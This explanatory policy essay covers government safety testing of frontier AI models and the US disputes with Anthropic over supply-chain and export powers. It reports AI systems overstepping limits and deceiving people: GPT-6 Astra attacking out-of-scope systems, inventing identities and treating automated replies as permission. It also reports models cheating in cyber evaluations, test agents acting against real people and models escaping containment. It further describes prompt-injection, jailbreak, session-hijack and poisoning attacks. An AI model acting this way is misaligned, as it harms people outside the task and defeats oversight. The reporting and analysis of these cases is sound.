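Testing starts with a voluntary agreement between the government and the company. The American institute signed its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and testing before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

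The developer then gives the testers access, often to a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Developers usually train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate programs, called classifiers, that monitor the traffic and block what the model fails to refuse. If testers leave these safeguards on and the model refuses to write an attack, they don't learn whether it could have written one. Removing the safeguards shows what someone could do if they stole the weights or found a way around every safeguard. It also overstates what an ordinary customer can do, so testers need a second exercise in which they leave the safeguards on and try to get past them.

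Some testing happens in classified settings, where specialists can use knowledge of real weapons that they could not send to a company. CAISI brings in experts from other agencies through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Even in classified settings, scores depend on testing choices that readers of the results rarely see. AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when testers allow them more computing power, so a low limit can make a model look safer than it is. In July 2026, AISI also reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

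After testing, the testers report to the developer and to officials, and they sometimes publish a summary. The weakest part of the arrangement is what it requires the developer to do with the report. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no duty to fix a fault or delay a launch. The findings may still matter elsewhere in government, and CAISI helped restore the Anthropic models that the June 2026 export directive took offline.

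### What the British tests found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release on 3 September 2026, and published its own account on 28 September. The tests examined alignment as much as hacking skill. The testers gave the model a security task inside a simulation and checked whether it attacked software outside the permitted scope. They looked particularly for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that many other programs rely on.

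GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a human probably hadn't written the reply.

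OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had claimed that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stayed within its authorised scope more reliably. Part of its evidence was a simulation of internal coding work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post from the software-security company Socket.

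Both findings can be correct because they concern different situations. Astra's 34 flags amount to about one per 1,600 ordinary coding tasks. AISI drew on earlier incidents to put the model in situations where a similar attack was possible and useful, and an average over routine work shows little about how a model behaves in those situations. Even the average rate would produce more than 600 serious flags over a million tasks. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

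AISI names "simulation awareness" as the main limitation of its result. A model that detects a simulation may attack more freely because nothing is at stake, or less freely because it is being watched. The 29.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would do this on the real internet, but good evidence that it can. The rise from one model to the next is also informative, unless the newer model is better at recognising simulations.

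The newest British testing measures only capability. On 1 December 2026 AISI published tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with an American security firm, SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route for the attacker, and its defences are much stronger. The model starts on a machine with network access but no login details, and has to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research department's systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

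The figures below show how quickly the tests have become too easy for the models. The attack on "The Last Ones", the older and easier network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it. The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one run that an unrelated fault cut short.

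| Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| Best closed model by July 2026 | The Last Ones | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer, but its caveats about the test are substantial. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. None of this explains the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time.

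Testing dangerous models has also created risks of its own. AISI used to run some cyber tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that during a routine evaluation AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident, and changed its testing security. It ran Zero Energy without internet access. A specialist government body made the same kind of mistake as the companies, which is a reason to doubt that moving tests into government makes them safer by default.

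### Do tests of Chinese models serve trade policy?

CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025, comparing them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. In one test, it planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents built on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals), R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

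CAISI said it did the work because Trump's AI Action Plan required it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and it presented the results as a warning about risks to developers, consumers and national security. Those are fair reasons to measure how easily someone can hijack an agent. But the evaluation also found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average, which is a selling point and has no bearing on safety. Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, so the evaluation plainly served trade policy as well. That doesn't make the hijacking figures wrong, and sceptics can repeat the test because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

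The assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 looks more like a pure security exercise. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's launch and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. It does not compare prices. On 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 on average. K3 was still the strongest open-weight model on this benchmark, scoring 32% against 24% for the previous leader, the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

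UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. The American models look stronger partly because the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions keep. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and nobody can recall its weights once they are public. A weaker model that anyone can run without restrictions may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that its developer monitors.

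Tests like these also give export officials a measure they need of how far Chinese models trail the frontier. AISI estimated in 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Export controls are meant to preserve this lead, but a shrinking gap in one skill can't show whether the controls have failed or have kept the gap from shrinking faster.

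CAISI's publication decisions matter as much as its testing. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The following month, the centre and the British published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. One publication is weak evidence of a policy, but if the centre continued to release unflattering results about Chinese models while keeping results about American models secret, foreign governments would have good reason to treat its work as marketing.

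Britain has less to gain from such a comparison because it has no frontier developer as large as the American ones, and its firms use both American and Chinese models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises against copying any tighter American restrictions on Chinese AI, because a ban would do most harm to British companies that cannot afford the largest American laboratories' fees. It cites an estimate from the venture capital firm A16Z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Chatham House thinks Britain's real asset is AISI's technical credibility, which is a reason to keep AISI's tests away from trade disputes.

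### What developers changed

The clearest fixes prompted by government testing date from 2025 and concern safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI's testers had found a way to take control of a session in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The attack combined two software flaws with a trick that hijacked the AI, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that a jailbreak discovered by government testers had led it to restructure part of its defences. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are specific and unflattering enough to be believable.

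AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides a broader measure. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement, and adds that every system tested remained vulnerable to some bypass. AISI was working with the companies throughout and probably deserves some of the credit, but it is impossible to say how much because developers also had commercial reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

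Tests of behaviour have fewer demonstrable results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools outside the company, and with tighter security inside the company. It took these measures because of the Hugging Face incident and its decision to place Astra at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which none of its earlier models had reached. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes that decision to the company's own investigation, in which the model broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. AISI's result may also have had some influence, but the model still had the fault AISI measured when it reached customers, and the protection came from safeguards around the model.

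The same happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale about two weeks before AISI published the Zero Energy results, so a customer who wanted the government's findings before buying would have had to wait. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the product had stricter safeguards.

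The British tests had a quicker effect outside the laboratories. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, used the Zero Energy result to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists his advice, which includes fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and disconnecting any old system that its owner can't patch or monitor. Haigh conceded that none of this advice was new, and cautioned that the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Still, a measured result gives a hospital's IT manager a stronger case for security funding than a general warning does, whether or not the developer cooperates afterwards.

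In the United States, CAISI has published only a small share of its 40-odd evaluations, and according to the Associated Press it has stopped publishing altogether. Congress began asking why in August 2026. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, but AISI's practice suggests that an institute can publish scores, conditions and limitations without revealing those details. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a developer fixed the problems CAISI found.

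### Washington's voluntary checks

Federal policy in 2026 added more testing but did not require companies to take part. President Trump's executive order of 2 June left pre-release testing voluntary, and in early August the White House finalised a framework for it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers the hacking capabilities of advanced American models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or when companies would start. The White House had still not released the text in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check which models count as advanced, or what result would worry the government.

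The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported at the time, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) supports the accord, arguing that agencies take years to write rules and AI moves faster than that. It argues that outside evaluators already working inside the companies could check further promises, such as a pledge to use at least 75% of computing power to serve users, without a new regulator.

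Testing that starts this year is more useful than a rule that arrives in 2029, but evaluators need some protection from the companies they examine. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or dispense with them, and that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asks what role is left for government testers if the companies hire their own. One sensible answer is that only the government can use classified knowledge to test for weapons risks, and only it can check the private evaluators without being paid by the companies. CAISI would need far more than $10 million a year to do both.

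In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of AI policy. Clayton leads a new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and the federal government's responsibility for it. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the force would leave industry with the main role in managing the risks. Its charter also calls for a review of how companies report hacks and other incidents, and for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

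The force has some civilian members. One of its three vice chairs is the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that by mid-October the force had told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

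Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", an attitude that leads teams to cut precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, objects that the appointments make model safety a matter of executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the testing centre had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, but it could also mean that an official with an interest in a company's success sees a bad test result first.

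### What state law adds

States have begun to build a civilian alternative in which private auditors check AI systems on terms set by law. California went furthest in 2026, with two companion laws. Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. They address a weakness of the White House Accord, because auditors who answer to a public standard put themselves at risk by favouring a client.

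Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations on 18 November that would go much further. The state would write baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its successors. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. If it did, a failed test would have a legal consequence, which no CAISI result has by itself.

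New York relies more on disclosure. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A regulator can then verify whether a company did what it promised, whereas CAISI and AISI mostly verify how a model behaves. An auditor reading company records would not discover that a model attacks outside its permitted scope when it can.

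States also lack a national tester's classified knowledge of weapons, and a company can argue that fifty sets of rules are worse than one. A binding federal law would solve both problems, and the November 2026 elections made such a law more likely, though still not probable. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, but probably not the 67 votes there and 290 in the House of Representatives needed to override a presidential veto. He sees a better chance for narrower measures with bipartisan support, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory reporting of incidents to Congress.

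## What happened when Washington used security powers against an AI developer?

In 2026 the American government used two security powers against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In March the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of Claude. In June the Commerce Department used export law to restrict the company's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A developer can't ignore either power the way it can ignore a bad result from a voluntary test. Both powers come from laws that Congress passed before today's chatbots existed, so officials and judges have had to decide how broadly to interpret the old wording.

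### A contract dispute

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In 2025 the company supplied a version for national-security users, Claude Gov, and won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The Pentagon knew about these limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance for its facilities.

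In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new contract permitting "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

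Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, did not want a supplier to have a veto over military operations. He met Amodei on 24 February, called his concerns "understandable" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

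Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Formal letters dated 3 March followed. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received such a designation before.

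### The case for and against the designation

Supply-chain powers let the government exclude a supplier whose products might let someone spy on or damage government systems. A typical case would be a foreign manufacturer that hides malicious code in a router. Hegseth relied on two such laws, and small differences in wording decided the court cases. Congress passed the original version of the first, Section 3252 of the military code, in 2010. The second, Section 4713 of the procurement code, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

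| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
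| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He based the claim of hostility on Anthropic's insistence on its terms, its statements to the press, and a question from one of its executives about Claude's use in an operation.

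Anthropic replied that it has no access to a model once the department has installed it. It can't see what soldiers ask, change the model, or switch it off. An update means installing a whole new model, which the department and its contractors test beforehand. The government didn't rebut this evidence, and instead argued more narrowly that Anthropic might poison a future version.

Poisoning is a reasonable concern. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular signal, and ordinary tests might never trigger the hidden behavior. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. The government's remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company.

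### Two courts disagree

Lin ruled that the government's reasons did not meet the definition in Section 3252. Congress wrote that law to deal with covert sabotage, and a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not acting covertly. She also found that officials had skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters only asserted that none were available. The department's own rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, had written it instead.

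Lin did not believe that security was the real motive. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed using Mythos in sensitive government work. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling still allowed the department to buy its AI elsewhere.

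The D.C. Circuit, however, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under Section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the central step in their reasoning was that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude's design, in the ordinary meaning of the word, when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they held that a supplier's motive doesn't matter under this law. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law.

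The majority's practical concern was reliability. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. He pointed out that Claude had already refused some requests from government users. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says, however, that Anthropic had resolved those problems. Lin's order describes a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov.

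Lin had found that Anthropic could not enforce its contract terms on a model the department was already running. The appeals judges thought Anthropic could train those terms into the next model. Both can be true. A commander has good reason to want to know what a model will refuse before relying on it in battle, but the department could test each version for refusals or demand a contractual promise about what the model will do. If neither was enough, it could choose another supplier.

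The majority's interpretation of "manipulate" is also very broad. Every developer trains its models to do some things and not others, and much of safety training teaches them to refuse requests. A model that won't help make a nerve agent has been "manipulated" in the same sense. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would also count as a supply-chain risk. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented for a similar reason. She argued that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling forces a contractor to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national-security threat.

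The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The appeals court majority thought he was reacting to a failed negotiation, while Lin thought he was retaliating for public criticism. The timing fits either account, because Anthropic rejected the terms and publicly explained why in the same week. The scale of the original response favours Lin's account, because a buyer who is merely unhappy with a contract doesn't need to forbid all its other suppliers from trading with the company. But the appeals court was reviewing only the narrower formal designation.

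On due process, the majority held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision. It accepted that the matter was urgent, noting that war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. But Hegseth had allowed up to six months for the transition away from Claude, which makes the claim of urgency less convincing.

### What the designation does now

The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department. The appeals ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records that the Justice Department told the court in the California case that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. The Pentagon planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business'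 *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*, which cites Bloomberg.

Contractors may have to find every place where Claude contributes to their defence work, report it to the government and stop using it if ordered. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it will depend on the case whether these duties cover general office work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* recommends treating the order as binding despite the injunction in California, because that injunction concerns a different law.

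Anthropic had warned that the original measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The appeals court called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" when it refused in April to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It gave more weight to the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war.

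On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also objects that the majority excused missing procedures on the ground that they would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

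On 18 November, the administration opposed the request for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, a developer that publicises its safety restrictions gives the Pentagon evidence to use against it. That discourages developers from reporting honestly what their models can't safely do, which is a problem if the government wants those reports.

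### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department acted three months later because officials feared that people would use Claude for hacking. The Pentagon had complained instead that Claude might refuse to do things. The government used a compulsory power this time, ten days after Trump signed an order on 2 June that kept cooperation on testing voluntary.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic. Such a letter tells one company that it needs an export licence for particular items, without a public rule that applies to everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

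Lutnick gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that covers items at risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

According to press reports, an American company prompted the letter by telling senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards. Anyone who did so could use the models for hacking that the safeguards normally block, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

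Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. An internet address may show that a user is in Ohio, but not whether she is a foreign person under export law. The export restriction therefore also shut down the service inside the United States.

The government relaxed the shutdown after two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick signed a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. That was a sensible group to start with, because the hacking skills that worried officials also help defenders find flaws in their own systems.

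On the same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process. The company complied without receiving a letter, perhaps because everyone in the industry had seen what happened to Anthropic.

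On 30 June the Commerce Department ended the directive for both models, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records. Anthropic added guardrails, and CAISI helped bring the models back. The episode lasted 18 days.

### Is using a model an export?

Export controls usually apply to something that moves, such as a chip or, under the unenforced diffusion framework of January 2025, a copy of a model's weights. A customer who uses a model online never receives the weights. Her computer sends a request through an application programming interface (API) to a server that the developer controls, which runs the model and sends back an answer.

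Under the June letter, Anthropic needed a licence before Fable 5 could list the risks in a lease for a lawyer in Toronto, even though the model would stay on its server and she would receive only the list. Three advisory opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), dated 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of software as outside export control if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote.

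Lutnick's letter also appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, which Mayer Brown believes had never happened before. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The second legal ground was a regulation on military intelligence that names particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

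The government has a reasonable argument on substance. If a model writes working attack code on request, a foreign spy can benefit even if the weights never leave California. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have wanted to control only this kind of dangerous output, without claiming authority over AI models generally. But a licence requirement limited to dangerous output would not have affected the Toronto lawyer's lease.

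Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority now. The bill is some evidence of that, but legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has. When BIS restricted the renting of American chips abroad in November 2026, it attached the licence to the chips and published a numerical threshold. That approach is much easier to defend because shipping a chip is clearly an export.

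Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a judge to strike down the directive, arguing that it exceeded the department's statutory powers. The directive's withdrawal at the end of June restored access, but the department could still use the same legal theory in another letter.

### Was the shutdown justified?

Critics object that the government published no criteria. Other developers could not tell what weakness would bring them a similar letter, and Anthropic's customers could not plan for one. This is a serious problem because AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. If one bypass is enough to justify a shutdown, officials can shut down any advanced model they choose. A usable rule would have to specify how easy a bypass must be, and how much harm the model must be able to do afterwards, to justify a shutdown. Mayer Brown suggests that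 BIS could publish technical thresholds in its existing temporary export category for new technologies.

They also object that there was no appeal. Companies can still sue, as Legion did, but a court may be too slow to help. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later, on 26 March, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). That is fast for a court. At the same speed, a customer who sued on the day of the June shutdown would have won an injunction about a day before the directive ended. A final judgment in the California case took more than five months.

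The damage to allies was the most avoidable. The letter applied equally to a hospital in Canada and a military unit in China. The sudden loss of access gave businesses and governments in friendly countries a strong reason to want AI that Washington can't switch off. As Anthropic described it, the June exemption also left out allied customers, although they have infrastructure to defend too.

Defenders of the directive can point to its speed. Commerce needed only one signature, while Congress would have needed at least months to pass a law. A public rule would have told attackers about the weakness while they could still use it. The risk was also real, and Mayer Brown, which is critical of the legal reasoning, accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. The restriction was temporary and ended once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards,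 which is what a safety regulator would hope for.

The last point depends on whether the repair worked. Testers can check this by trying the original method again, along with variations on it. The variations matter because a developer can often block one phrasing of a dangerous request without fixing the underlying weakness. Publishing a summary of such a test, without revealing the attack method, would have given customers and other governments better grounds for confidence than withdrawing the letter did.

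The need to act quickly justifies acting before all the evidence is in, but it doesn't justify the choice of an export power. An American criminal could have used the same bypass as a foreign spy, and a restriction on foreign persons would not have stopped him. American users lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality. If it could have, the directive would have blocked harmless users in Canada while leaving the model available to malicious users in the United States. An order to suspend the dangerous capability for everyone until Anthropic had fixed the safeguard would have fitted the problem much better.

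### What a power to block releases would need

Anthropic says it favours a law that would let the government block the release of dangerous models. Such a law could fix the mismatch in the June directive, because it would apply based on the danger a model poses rather than the nationality of its users. The two disputes give a fairly good idea of what the law would need to include.

The law would need a published threshold that combines what a model can do with how well its safeguards hold. For biological weapons, it might set a maximum number of successes in 100 attempts to guide a novice, as the product regulator does in the hypothetical example at the start. For hacking, it might combine the severity of the attacks a model can complete with the hours that skilled testers need to get past its safeguards. The exact test questions could stay secret. Regulators would have to revise the thresholds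 often, because models have quickly outgrown AISI's tests.

Developers would have to hand over their models before release, which they now do voluntarily. The testers would need a deadline, perhaps 30 days, so that they couldn't block a model by never finishing. They would also need far more staff than CAISI can afford. The law would have to specify whether a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. Allowing release would favour innovation, while automatically extending the deadline would favour safety but reward a slow or underfunded agency.

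The officials who decide should have no commercial dealings with the company. Michael negotiated Anthropic's contract and then assessed the risk of buying from it, so it was hard to believe the assessment was independent. The law should also forbid blocking a model because its developer voiced public criticism or refused to permit certain uses. Otherwise, an administration could use a safety law to punish a company for being too cautious.

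In an emergency, the agency could issue an immediate order that expires after two or three weeks unless it shows its evidence to a judge, in closed session where necessary. The agency would have to give written reasons and explain why a smaller measure, such as disabling one function, would not be enough. Section 3252 already has a similar requirement, which Hegseth met with a standard sentence. Because the appeals court was willing to overlook procedural failures under Section 4713, a new law should provide that an order lapses if officials skip a required step.

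Even a well-drafted law could not stop Moonshot AI from publishing a model in China, and blocking a release is useless once people have downloaded the weights. Such a law also would not have prevented the July intrusion into Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test. To prevent escapes like that, legislators would have to regulate how companies contain dangerous models during development and give inspectors access to the laboratories before a model is ready for release.

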